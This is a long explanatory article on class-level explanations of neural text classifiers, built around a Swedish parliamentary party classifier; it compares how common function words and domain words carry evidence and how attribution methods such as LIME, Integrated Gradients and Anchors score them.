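# Class-level explanations of neural text classifiers: telling domain words from common-word frequencies

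## What a class explanation is, and why common words matter in it

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review as positive or negative, an email as spam or not spam, or a parliamentary speech with the party of the member who gave it. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which have too many internal numbers for anyone to tell from them why a text received its label. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a trained classifier, mostly one text at a time. A class explanation instead describes the features that the classifier relies on across a whole class, usually as a ranked list of words.

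*Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to one of the two main parties, the Moderates or the Social Democrats. The explanation of one Social Democrat's speech consisted of ten words. Two were political, "NATO membership" and "the coalition government", each a single word in Swedish. The other eight were common words like "is", "as", "we" and "to". An explanation of a class has to hold over many speeches, and the evidence for the Moderates also mixed political terms, such as "unemployment insurance" and "tax increases", with common words, such as "as" and "one". Anyone who follows Swedish politics can interpret "unemployment insurance", but it is less obvious how to interpret "as".

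### One text, one class, the whole model

A classifier receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A common way to explain a label is to give each token an attribution score, which measures how much the token pushed the classifier towards or away from a class. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining models after training, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) write such an explanation as a function E(x, c), which takes a text x of d tokens and a class c and returns d scores, one per token. The scores apply only to that text and class. "Tax" might score high in a speech on the budget and near zero in a speech on fisheries, and neither score describes how the classifier treats "tax" in general.

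This is a local explanation, because it accounts for a single prediction. A global explanation summarises some aspect of the entire model, such as how it relates words to each other. Madsen and colleagues place class explanations between the two, as summaries of the model for one selected class. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) uses only two categories, local and global, and Saynova and colleagues count class explanations as global.

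However the categories are defined, most work is on local explanations. Danilevsky and colleagues put only four of the papers they covered in the global category, partly because they were looking for explanations that justify single predictions. Madsen and colleagues list one approach under class explanations, which explains a class through human concepts such as film genre. One reason, according to *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), is that understanding a model's whole logic often requires a special kind of model or major changes to an existing one, while local methods apply more widely. Saynova and colleagues avoided this problem by building their class explanation from many local ones.

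### Kinds of words, and two ways for a word to be evidence

A content word, like "tax", "reduce" or "unemployed", has meaning on its own, while a function word, like "the" or "of", mainly marks grammatical relations. Stop words are very frequent words that carry little information for the task. Domain words are content words tied to the subject matter of the texts, such as "tax cuts" in political debate.

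Grammar determines whether a word is a content word or a function word, whereas stop words and domain words depend on the texts and the task, so a content word is not always a domain word. The Swedish noun "talman", meaning the speaker of the parliament, is a content word, but Saynova and colleagues give it as an example of a stop word in parliamentary debates, where it is part of the procedure. "Beautiful" is a content word too, but hardly a domain word in a debate on the budget. Saynova and colleagues name adverbs among the typical content words, yet the adverb "also" is their own example of a common word whose rate means little to a human reader.

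Suddaby and Ross (2026) point out in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* that there is no single authoritative list of function words, and that researchers often just use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their texts. Lists made this way include content words. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), which compares human essays and encyclopedia entries with ChatGPT's, uses only the 27 most frequent words because many content words appear soon after that; "life" is 30th. Any statement about how much a classifier relies on common words therefore depends on which list the analyst used.

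Words also differ in how they give evidence. "Unemployment insurance" is missing from many speeches, and its mere appearance can point towards a party, which makes it a presence signal. "Also" appears in the speeches of every party, so a single use is almost no evidence of the speaker's party. But if the members of one party use it slightly more often than their opponents, its rate is evidence, and this is called a frequency signal. A person reading a speech will notice a mention of unemployment insurance but would rarely notice a slightly higher rate of "also", which a model trained on a hundred thousand speeches may well pick up.

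### What function words reveal about authors

Research on authorship gives good reason not to dismiss common-word frequencies as noise. The classic case is *The Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution. Historians generally attribute 43 of them to Hamilton, 14 to Madison and five to Jay. Three are joint work, and 12 were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle those 12 by counting words. Hamilton and Madison wrote very much alike, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words.

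Mosteller and Wallace distrusted words like "war", which is frequent in an essay on the armed forces and rare in one on voting. They called such words contextual and looked for words whose rate barely changes with the topic. They kept 30 of 165 candidates, most of them function words or other words of little topical content, and estimated each man's rate for each word from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. For each disputed essay, they calculated how probable each word's count was if Hamilton had written the essay and if Madison had, and took the ratio of the two probabilities. They then multiplied the 30 ratios together.

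The best single word for telling the two men apart was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per 6,000. Madison used "also" more, with 80 occurrences in his text against 26 in Hamilton's. A 500-word text by either man would contain "also" less than once on average, so that word alone is weak evidence, and the strength comes from adding up small contributions from many words.

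Mosteller and Wallace attributed all 12 essays to Madison. After corrections, the odds for Madison were 80 to 1 in the weakest case, No. 55, and 800 to 1 in the next weakest. The calculated odds for the rest were far higher, but Mosteller and Wallace warned against taking them at face value, since no such calculation accounts for blunders or heavy editing by Hamilton. They were surprised that a group of eight very common words, including "to", "of", "by" and "also", provided more evidence than "upon" or any group of rarer words. Some of the rarer words were evidence just by being present, as with "whilst", where a single use points to Madison. So a function word can also give a presence signal if one author hardly ever uses it.

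They also ran a simpler analysis, which is perhaps more instructive for anyone about to read a list of keywords. They chose and weighted words using half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. They measured the distance between the two authors in standard deviations, which compares it with the variation among each man's own papers.

| Words | Half used to choose and weight them | Other half |
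|---|---|---|
| "upon" | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| common function words and a sample of rarer ones | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| more meaningful words, such as "innovation", "language" and "vigor" | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| all groups together | 6.9 | 4.5 |

Part of the drop may come from a change of material, because Madison's second half included a long paper on neutral trade. But this dependence on subject matter is the danger with contextual words. The ones most meaningful to a reader looked like good evidence in the papers used to select them, and most of that evidence disappeared when the material changed.

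Researchers still compare texts by their common words. When Suddaby and Ross compared novels by their 300 most frequent words, *Frankenstein* was much closer to Mary Shelley's other works than to her husband's. They had first removed pronouns, which they considered too dependent on genre and topic. Mosteller and Wallace had likewise warned that pronouns and auxiliary verbs are less neutral than they seem.

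These studies gave the common words to the method. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network can learn from such words by itself. They trained a separate GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token of a text, for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They trained each model on about 643,000 tokens of its author's books, then measured how well it predicted a book held back from training. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on the book's own author predicted it best.

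Stropkay and colleagues then replaced every content word with a placeholder and trained again. The models still learned recognisable patterns for five of the eight authors. When the researchers replaced the function words instead, the models did so for six. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, and both did worse than the full text. The function words came from a standard list of English stop words, so the line between function and content words is as vague in the experiment as in such lists. The placeholders also preserve some sentence structure, but structure cannot fully explain the results, because models trained only on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) succeeded for just three authors.

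A neural network can thus learn to use common words to tell authors apart when it has little other information. It is still unclear how much a model depends on them when it sees the whole text, and Stropkay and colleagues concede that they cannot say which features drive their results.

Word habits are harder to attribute to a party than to a single author such as Hamilton, because a party has hundreds of members with habits of their own. Saynova and colleagues raise the possibility that learned patterns in stop words come from a few people who speak very often. The rate of "also" would then be good evidence of who is speaking but not of what distinguishes the party, and it might fail once those members left parliament. Length also matters, since speeches are much shorter than novels. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) includes very short texts and changes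 of genre among the cases where word frequencies alone are not enough.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

If a classifier has picked up the rate of "also" along with mentions of unemployment insurance, an explanation of it can be judged on both faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a program that learns from human-written explanations to produce fluent justifications for a model's decisions. These will sound right but may have nothing to do with how the model decided. When an explanation has legal consequences, they regard one that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. In *Aligning Faithful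 Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Madsen and colleagues make a similar distinction but describe the second kind of explanation more favorably. They call faithful explanations "functionally-grounded" and explanations that are useful to people "human-grounded". Researchers can test usefulness, for example, by giving people an explanation and checking whether they can then predict what the model does with new texts. On this view, some loss of faithfulness is unavoidable, because people want one or two causes and a large model's predictions have a great many. Madsen and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the faithfulness of attribution scores.

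A class explanation consisting of "unemployment insurance", "tax cuts" and "labour market policy" reads well and is a fair description of Swedish politics. But it describes the classifier poorly if most of the classifier's correct labels depend on small differences in the rates of common words. This may be true in the Swedish case, where the explanations of 1,789 out of 2,000 speeches leaned towards common words, by the score that Saynova and colleagues use to separate them from domain words.

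Saynova and colleagues associate content words with human-grounded explanation and stop words with functionally-grounded explanation. This pairing is useful but inexact. A classifier may depend on "tax cuts", in which case the plausible list is also faithful, and a list full of "the" and "of" can still contain common words the classifier doesn't rely on. Both kinds of list therefore need to be tested against the model.

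Setting the common words aside can be reasonable. A political scientist who wants to know how two parties talk about work has little use for "as", and Saynova and colleagues argue that confirming that a model relies on content words helps to validate it. But someone deciding whether to trust the classifier on next year's speeches also needs to know about the common words. A list that omits them is misleading if readers aren't told how much of the classifier's evidence it leaves out.

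The analyst first prepares the texts and counts their words. Next, the analyst scores the words in individual texts, combines the scores into one list per class, and repeats the training to see whether the same words reappear. Finally, the analyst separates the domain words from the common ones, tests which words the classifier depends on, and interprets the list in context.

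## Preparing the texts and counting words before explaining the model

Saynova and colleagues took 104,842 speeches by Social Democrats and 62,160 by Moderates from a public dataset of debates in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. According to Rødven-Eide, in *The Riksdag's open data*, the dataset contains all debates from the parliamentary years 1993/94 to 2017/18. Saynova and colleagues then cleaned, reduced and divided the speeches, and such choices limit what an explanation can mean. A word that the analyst deletes can't appear in the explanation, and a word typical of one talkative member may look typical of the whole party.

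### Give-away words and procedural speeches

Members constantly name their opponents in debate, so a classifier could do well just by learning that people who talk about the Moderates are often Social Democrats. A political scientist would learn nothing from that. To keep the classifier from relying on such references, Saynova and colleagues blanked out words containing the stem of a party name, along with words that an automatic tagger had marked as referring to people on the political spectrum. They describe the rule as coarse and admit that it missed some references. A few of these appear in the final word lists.

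Other researchers make different choices about which words to remove. In *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of speeches from 29 parliaments, many of them labelled left or right according to the speaker's party. They replaced party names with a placeholder, so that "I am speaking on behalf of" is no longer followed by the name of the speaker's party. But they kept other names, because a speaker's stance on Brexit, for example, may come from their politics. A classifier trained on this data can use such names as evidence, and its explanation may well include them.

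Some words that give away a speaker's party are not names, so a list of party names would not catch them. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, trained a classifier to tell Liberals from conservatives in the Canadian House of Commons. In question period, the two words most typical of the governing Liberals were "hon" and "member", which ministers use to address whoever asked the question, as in "the hon. member for Halifax West".

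Purely procedural speeches are easier to deal with. Saynova and colleagues removed speeches shorter than 50 words because the ones they read were almost all procedural. Çöltekin and colleagues removed everything the chair said and any speech under 500 or over 20,000 characters. Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, removed speeches under 30 tokens and report better results for eight of nine parties. However, their table without the short speeches shows a higher speech count than the table with them, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the removal. A length limit is also crude, because it keeps long procedural speeches and discards short, pointed replies. The resulting explanation applies only to the longer speeches.

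### Balancing the classes

In the raw Swedish data, a program that labelled every speech "Social Democrat" would be right 63 percent of the time. Saynova and colleagues discarded Social Democrat speeches until the two parties were balanced, which lowers that figure to 50 percent and makes accuracy easier to interpret. This left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for producing explanations. The total is about 61,000 per party, so they discarded roughly two in five Social Democrat speeches.

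Balancing equalises only the number of speeches, so the two halves can still differ in their years, topics and, above all, speakers.

### When one person's habits pass for a party's

If a classifier has learned the habits of a few frequent speakers, splitting the speeches randomly into training and test sets will hide the problem. Suppose a Moderate who gives 500 speeches often says "in particular". Most of the 500 go into the training set and the rest into the test set, so the phrase also predicts the Moderates in testing. The speaker is then a confound, a factor that varies with the party and could produce the same predictions.

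Hirst and colleagues found this problem in earlier work on the US Senate. A classifier had separated the 25 most conservative senators from the 25 most liberal with up to 94 percent accuracy, but its training data included speeches from earlier years by 44 of the 50 senators in the test, so it might have learned how these individuals talk. On moderate senators, accuracy was as low as 52 percent, although moderates are presumably harder to classify anyway.

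The remedy is to put all of a speaker's speeches in either the training set or the test set. Hirst and colleagues merged everything a member said into a single document. Sulollari and colleagues split their data by member. Çöltekin and colleagues did the same for their left–right task and took at most 20 speeches from each person, because a few people, such as party leaders, give most of the speeches.

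Saynova and colleagues report no split by speaker. Linköping University's *100 years of plentitude* describes another Swedish corpus, with a million speeches by 6,000 members, or about 170 each. At that rate, a random split puts nearly every regular speaker in both the training and test data. The reported accuracy might therefore be too high for members outside the training data, and some words in the class explanation might be particular to individual speakers. The published results can't settle either point, but a new experiment could test both by splitting the Linköping corpus by speaker, since it links speeches to named members. A split by debate would also be useful, because speeches from the same debate share a topic and many of its words.

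Some indirect evidence suggests that the Swedish result would hold for speakers the classifier had not been trained on. Çöltekin and colleagues tested a simple classifier on random portions of the training speeches and on new speakers. They measured F1, which combines the share of speeches given a label that deserve it with the share of speeches deserving the label that receive it. For Sweden, the score was 75.5 in both tests. For Austria, it fell from 59.1 to 51.9 on new speakers, and they suggest that the separation of speakers may be the reason. But their Swedish task was to distinguish left from right, not Social Democrats from Moderates, and their limit of 20 speeches per speaker gave the classifier less opportunity to learn anyone's habits.

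Splitting the data by speaker does not remove every confound. Hirst and colleagues suspected that their classifier had learned the difference between government and opposition instead of ideology. They trained it on a parliament with a Liberal government and tested it on a later one with a Conservative government, and its performance collapsed. When they trained a new classifier on the later parliament, four of the ten words most typical of Liberals had become typical of Conservatives. "We" was typical of the governing party both times, probably because ministers use it to speak for the government. Both Swedish parties governed between 1993 and 2018, which weakens this confound, but the Social Democrats governed for about 16 of the 25 years.

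A party classifier's performance also depends on when the speeches were given. Yu, Kaufmann and Diermeier (2008), in *Classifying Party Affiliation from Political Speech*, trained a classifier on 2005 US House speeches and found that it worked better on recent Senate speeches than on older ones. Sapiro-Gheiler (2018) found that party classification gets worse on sessions of Congress four or more years away from the training data. The Swedish speeches cover 25 years, so their class explanation is an average over a period in which the issues changed.

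### How well people and models do

Saynova and colleagues asked two people to guess the party behind 100 speeches. The two people got 58 and 56 percent right. With only 100 speeches, neither result is clearly better than chance.

The two annotators agreed with each other more often than their accuracy would suggest. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both chose the two parties about equally often, they gave the same answer for about 70 of the 100 speeches. Two people who were right 58 and 56 percent of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on only 51. The annotators apparently relied on similar clues, which often misled them. Saynova and colleagues suspect that they were mainly looking for policy.

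The simplest model was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a speech and converts the total into a probability. It ignores word order, using a representation called a bag of words (Saynova, 2023, *Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications*). The researchers also tried sequences of two and three words.

The main classifier was BERT, a neural network that represents each token based on the tokens around it. The researchers took a version that the National Library of Sweden had trained on Swedish text and trained it further on the speeches.

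| Method | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| two annotators, 100 speeches | 58 and 56 | not reported |
| logistic regression, single words | 76.94 | 76.80 |
| logistic regression, two-word sequences | 73.19 | 73.05 |
| logistic regression, three-word sequences | 69.39 | 69.15 |
| logistic regression, all three together | 76.93 | 76.80 |
| BERT, test speeches | 78.44 | 76.66 |
| BERT, the 2,000 speeches kept for explanation | 79.95 | 78.27 |

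BERT is only 1.5 points more accurate than the logistic regression on single words, which means it classifies about 180 more speeches correctly if both were tested on the same 12,019. Its F1 score is very slightly lower. Adding longer word sequences to the single words didn't help. These results suggest that most of the evidence these models can use is in which words occur and how often, and that word order and context add little.

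The comparison doesn't prove that BERT works like a word counter, because two models can have similar accuracy while relying on different words and making mistakes on different speeches. It also doesn't show whether domain words or common words matter more, because the logistic regression was given both, and the words with the largest weights included "unemployed" and "also".

BERT may also have been at a disadvantage because it accepts at most 512 tokens, while logistic regression has no such limit. Saynova and colleagues truncated longer speeches to fit. The Swedish speeches that Çöltekin and colleagues selected average about 700 tokens, so BERT may have missed the end of many speeches.

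The Austrian results give another reason for caution. Sulollari and colleagues divided long speeches into pieces and averaged BERT's predictions over each speech, then over all of a member's speeches. At the member level, BERT's F1 was 0.89 for the Social Democrats and 0.85 for the Greens, compared with 0.78 and 0.72 for a logistic regression. The two models were almost equal for the right-wing FPÖ. The logistic regression tended to assign speeches that mentioned immigration to right-wing parties, even when a Social Democrat was speaking in favour of it. So context does help in that parliament, at least for some parties. The Austrian study had nine parties and split its data by speaker, so it is not a direct test of the Swedish result.

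### Recording how the classes differ

Before explaining any model, the analyst should record, from the texts alone, how word counts differ between the classes. If a word ranks high in the class explanation but occurs at nearly the same rate in both classes, the classifier may be using the word's context, or the explanation may be wrong.

Ranking words by how much two groups differ in using them is hard. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, show this with speeches on abortion in the US Senate from 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's, the most Democratic word was "to" and the most Republican was "the". Very common words have high rates, so even chance differences between the parties' rates are large.

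A common remedy is to delete stop words. Monroe and colleagues object that this would remove "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate on abortion. It would also leave in words like "Senate", which appeared Democratic only because it is frequent. Deleting stop words before training is also a problem for class explanations, because nobody can then find out whether the classifier would have used them.

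Ratios have the opposite problem, because rare words easily produce extreme ones by chance. A word that only one party uses has an infinite ratio. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

Their solution is the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior. It has four steps:

1. Count how often the word occurs in each class, *y*A and *y*B, and how many words each class contains in total, *n*A and *n*B.
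2. Add the same amount of imaginary text to both classes, *a*0 words in all, in which every word has its usual rate. A word that makes up 2 percent of ordinary text gets *a* = 0.02 × *a*0 extra occurrences. This is the prior. It is "informative" because it reflects real word rates, and "Dirichlet" is the name of the probability distribution behind it.
3. Calculate the log-odds of the word in each class and subtract: *d* = ln[(*y*A + *a*) / (*n*A + *a*0 − *y*A − *a*)] − ln[(*y*B + *a*) / (*n*B + *a*0 − *y*B − *a*)]. A positive *d* means that class A uses the word more.
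4. Divide *d* by its uncertainty. The variance is approximately 1/(*y*A + *a*) + 1/(*y*B + *a*), and *d* divided by the square root of the variance is the z-score, by which the analyst ranks the words.

The imaginary text brings the two classes' word frequencies closer together, so a word needs solid evidence to stand out. The last step ranks rare words lower because their ratios are unreliable. With a prior of 500 imaginary words per party per day, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top 20 Republican words, and words such as "infant", "brutal" and "brain" replaced them.

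An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. Suppose each class has 1,000 speeches of 500 words. A common word averages 10 occurrences per speech in class A and 8 in class B. A rare word averages 0.05 in A and 0.005 in B.

| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| occurrences in A and B | 10,000 and 8,000 | 50 and 5 |
| log-odds ratio *d*, prior of 10,000 words | 0.22 | 2.21 |
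| z-score, prior of 10,000 words | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| z-score, prior of 500,000 words | 10.7 | 4.2 |

The rare word ranks far higher by log-odds ratio, but the common word ranks higher by z-score because there is much more data to show that its smaller difference is real. A larger prior lowers both z-scores, and lowers the common word's by more, but it doesn't reverse the order here. Monroe and colleagues' method therefore makes common words less prominent without removing them, and the analyst should report the size of the prior along with the list.

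Later studies use the same method with some variations. *X-Blocks* (2026), which analyses the language of explanations for automated vehicles, bases the prior on word frequencies in its full corpus. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) does the same with the newspaper's articles, and also drops words that occur fewer than 100 times.

A word can get a high z-score for a party because a single member uses it often. The formula treats every occurrence as separate evidence, although 1,000 uses of "also" by one member are much weaker evidence about a party than 10 uses by each of 100 members.

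Counting texts instead of occurrences can reduce this problem. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) calculates log-odds from the share of documents that contain a word, to measure how widely people use it rather than how often. This suits presence signals but misses frequency signals, since a word that occurs eight or ten times per speech is in practically every speech of both classes. For common words, it would be better to calculate each member's rate and check whether the difference holds across members.

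### Why a slight difference in a common word can be worth more

The same two words show why a classifier might rely on "also" when a reader would not. Assume that the number of times a word occurs in a speech follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events with a fixed average rate. If the average is λA in class A and λB in class B, a speech with *k* occurrences gives this much evidence for A:

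*k* × ln(λA/λB) − (λA − λB)

The unit of evidence is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. One nat multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.7, and a negative value is evidence for B.

In a speech from class A, *k* is λA on average. The common word then gives an average of 10 × ln(10/8) − 2 = 0.23 nats of evidence, over three times as much as the rare word, which gives 0.05 × ln(10) − 0.045 = 0.07.

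The rare word's evidence comes almost entirely from a few speeches. A single appearance provides ln(10) − 0.045 = 2.26 nats of evidence for class A, which multiplies the odds of A over B by nearly ten. But the word is missing from 95 percent of the speeches in class A, and its absence is very slight evidence for B.

The common word provides a little evidence in almost every speech. Nine occurrences favour neither class, and each additional one adds 0.22 nats. The count often varies by three in either direction by chance, so in a single speech the word can easily favour the wrong class. But ten such words, if they varied independently, would give 2.3 nats on average, about as much as one appearance of the rare word.

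A classifier can add up such small amounts because it trains on tens of thousands of speeches per party, which is enough to estimate an average of 10 or 8 very precisely. A person who counted every "also" in 20 speeches from each party would still be unsure which party used it more. With the rare word, the person wouldn't need to count, because a single appearance is enough.

Real speeches fit the Poisson model only roughly. A member who often says "we" probably also often says "our", so common words together give less evidence than the sum of what each gives alone. The averages of 10 and 8 may also hide large differences between members of the same party.

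## Scoring the words of a single text

Word counts show how the parties' speeches differ, but not which differences the classifier uses. To find out, the analyst gives each word in an individual speech an attribution score. Most attribution methods compare the speech with an altered version, and the choice of alteration affects the scores of common words like "also" far more than those of domain words like "unemployment".

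### Deleting words

The simplest method is occlusion. The analyst deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how far the output falls:

score(*w*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for one class, such as the probability that a Moderate gave speech *x*. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) use the same idea to test other methods in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*. They treat a word as highly relevant if deleting it makes the output drop sharply. Occlusion ranked first in DocXEval, a 2026 benchmark of explanation methods. If a word is repeated, the analyst must decide whether to delete one occurrence or all of them.

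Occlusion can miss a word's importance when the other words in the text are enough to produce the same label. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, use a toy classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the label unchanged, so occlusion gives all three a score of zero.

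LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoids this problem by deleting many words at once. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software does it:

1. List the *d* distinct words in the text.
2. Pick a random number *s* from 1 to *d* and delete *s* randomly chosen words. Repeat this to get 5,000 altered texts.
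3. Run the classifier on each altered text and record its output *y*.
4. Give each altered text a weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*))² / 2ν²), so that texts closer to the original count for more. The default for ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25.
5. Describe each altered text by a list *z* with a 1 for every word it kept and a 0 for every word it lost. Then find the coefficients β that minimise Σ π(*y* − β₀ − β·*z*)² + λ‖β‖². The coefficient of a word is its score.

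At the default bandwidth, a text has a weight of 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 if it has lost half, and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths. The λ term discourages large coefficients but has little effect when there are many more altered texts than words.

The scores are approximate changes in probability. The guide in LIME's code repository uses a classifier that tells newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. The classifier gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME scored "Host" at 0.14 and "NNTP" at 0.12. Without these two words, the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Both words come from message headers, so the classifier was right for a bad reason, which its accuracy of 92.4 percent had not revealed. In the toy review, LIME gives all three words positive scores, with the highest for "good".

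LIME is less dependable for small scores. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the bandwidth, the score of the word "came" in one text went from negative to positive, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. Their guarantee that the scores stabilize also becomes very weak for texts with many distinct words. The reviews in their experiments had a few dozen distinct words, whereas a parliamentary speech can have hundreds. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list differences between repeated runs among the method's known problems. An analyst interested in common words should therefore run LIME several times on the same speech, because random variation can easily hide a small effect.

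According to its documentation, LIME by default deletes every occurrence of a word at once. Setting `bow=False` makes it treat each position separately, so the same word can be important the first time it appears and unimportant the second. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order, as BERT does. It also shows that LIME returns at most ten words unless the analyst asks for more. If the evidence in a speech consists of small contributions from 50 common words, this default leaves most of it unreported.

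Other packages make different choices. The source code of ferret, a toolkit for explaining language models, runs LIME with `bow=False`. ELI5 mixes two methods by default, giving a weight of 0.7 to deleting single occurrences of a word and 0.3 to deleting all of them. Two studies that report LIME scores for "also" may therefore have measured different things.

### Tracing the output back through the network

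A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient measures how much the output changes when one of these numbers changes very slightly. A score based on the gradient can miss an input that matters, because the gradient can be zero for that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

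Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline *x*′, such as a blank input, to the actual input *x*. The score of the input number *x*ᵢ is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, the analyst calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path, averages the results and multiplies by the distance from the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output.

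For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using all-zero embeddings as the baseline. The analyst adds up the scores of the numbers in a token's embedding to get the token's score. The scores of all tokens then add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Each occurrence of a repeated word has its own score, and in BERT these scores can differ because the surrounding words differ.

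Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the output, but it works backwards from the output one layer at a time. Each unit in the network passes its relevance *R* to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*(*j* ← *k*) = *z*ⱼₖ / Σⱼ *z*ⱼₖ × *R*ₖ

Here *z*ⱼₖ is the contribution of unit *j* to unit *k*, roughly the activity of *j* times the strength of the connection. If the contributions to a unit with a relevance of 2 are 3 and −1, the two units below it receive 3 and −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Finally, the analyst adds up the relevance over each token's embedding, as with Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores can depend on the network's implementation, since two networks with identical outputs for every input may produce different scores.

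Arras and colleagues applied relevance propagation to two classifiers of newsgroup posts, a neural network and a linear model that used word counts. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 80.19 and 80.10 percent. The linear model gave one score to each distinct word in a post, and "she" ranked among its 30 most relevant words for medicine because it occurred 18 times in a single post. The neural network's list for medicine consisted of words like "symptoms", "treatments" and "ulcers".

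Arras and colleagues conclude that the neural network is easier to explain, but its design may account for much of the difference. For each feature, the network keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the post, and relevance propagation assigns all of that feature's relevance to that position. Further uses of the same word in similar surroundings add nothing to the output and receive no relevance. A network like this can hardly learn a frequency signal, so its clean list is no evidence that BERT, which has no such step, would be unaffected by the rate of "also".

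### Words that are enough to keep the label

Anchors looks for a small set of words, the anchor, that is enough to preserve the classifier's label when other words are replaced at random, rather than scoring each word. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) describes the standard version for text. For each candidate anchor, the software makes copies of the text in which every word outside the anchor has a 1/2 probability of being replaced by a placeholder. The anchor's precision is the share of copies that keep the original label, and the software looks for the shortest anchor with a precision of at least 0.95. For a positive restaurant review, it returned "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97.

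Because Anchors treats each position separately, a word can drop out of the explanation when it appears more often in the text. Lopardo and Garreau showed this with a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor included "very" when a review used the word four times, but not after they added a fifth use, although the classifier still required it.

The cause is the threshold of 0.95. If the anchor contains only "good", the label stays the same as long as at least one "very" remains. If the text contains "very" four times, the probability of that is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.94, just below the threshold, so the anchor has to include a "very". With five, the probability is 0.97, so "good" alone is enough. Common words are the most repeated words in a speech, so Anchors is particularly likely to omit them.

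LIME has no such problem with this classifier and gives "very" and "good" equal scores, however often they occur. Lopardo and Garreau also compared the two methods on logistic regressions, where the model's own weights show which words matter most. They scored the overlap between those words and each explanation from 0 to 1. Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews but only 0.22 on film reviews, and LIME did better. This is an old result on simple classifiers, and the measure disadvantages Anchors, since a set of words that is enough to preserve a label need not contain the most important ones.

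Shapley values come from the theory of how to share a cost or a gain among participants. The analyst adds the words of a text one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output that each word causes. In the toy review with "good", "not" and "bad", this gives 2/3 to "good" and 1/6 to each of the others. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the change in the output, but the two methods can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

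### What the score of "also" depends on

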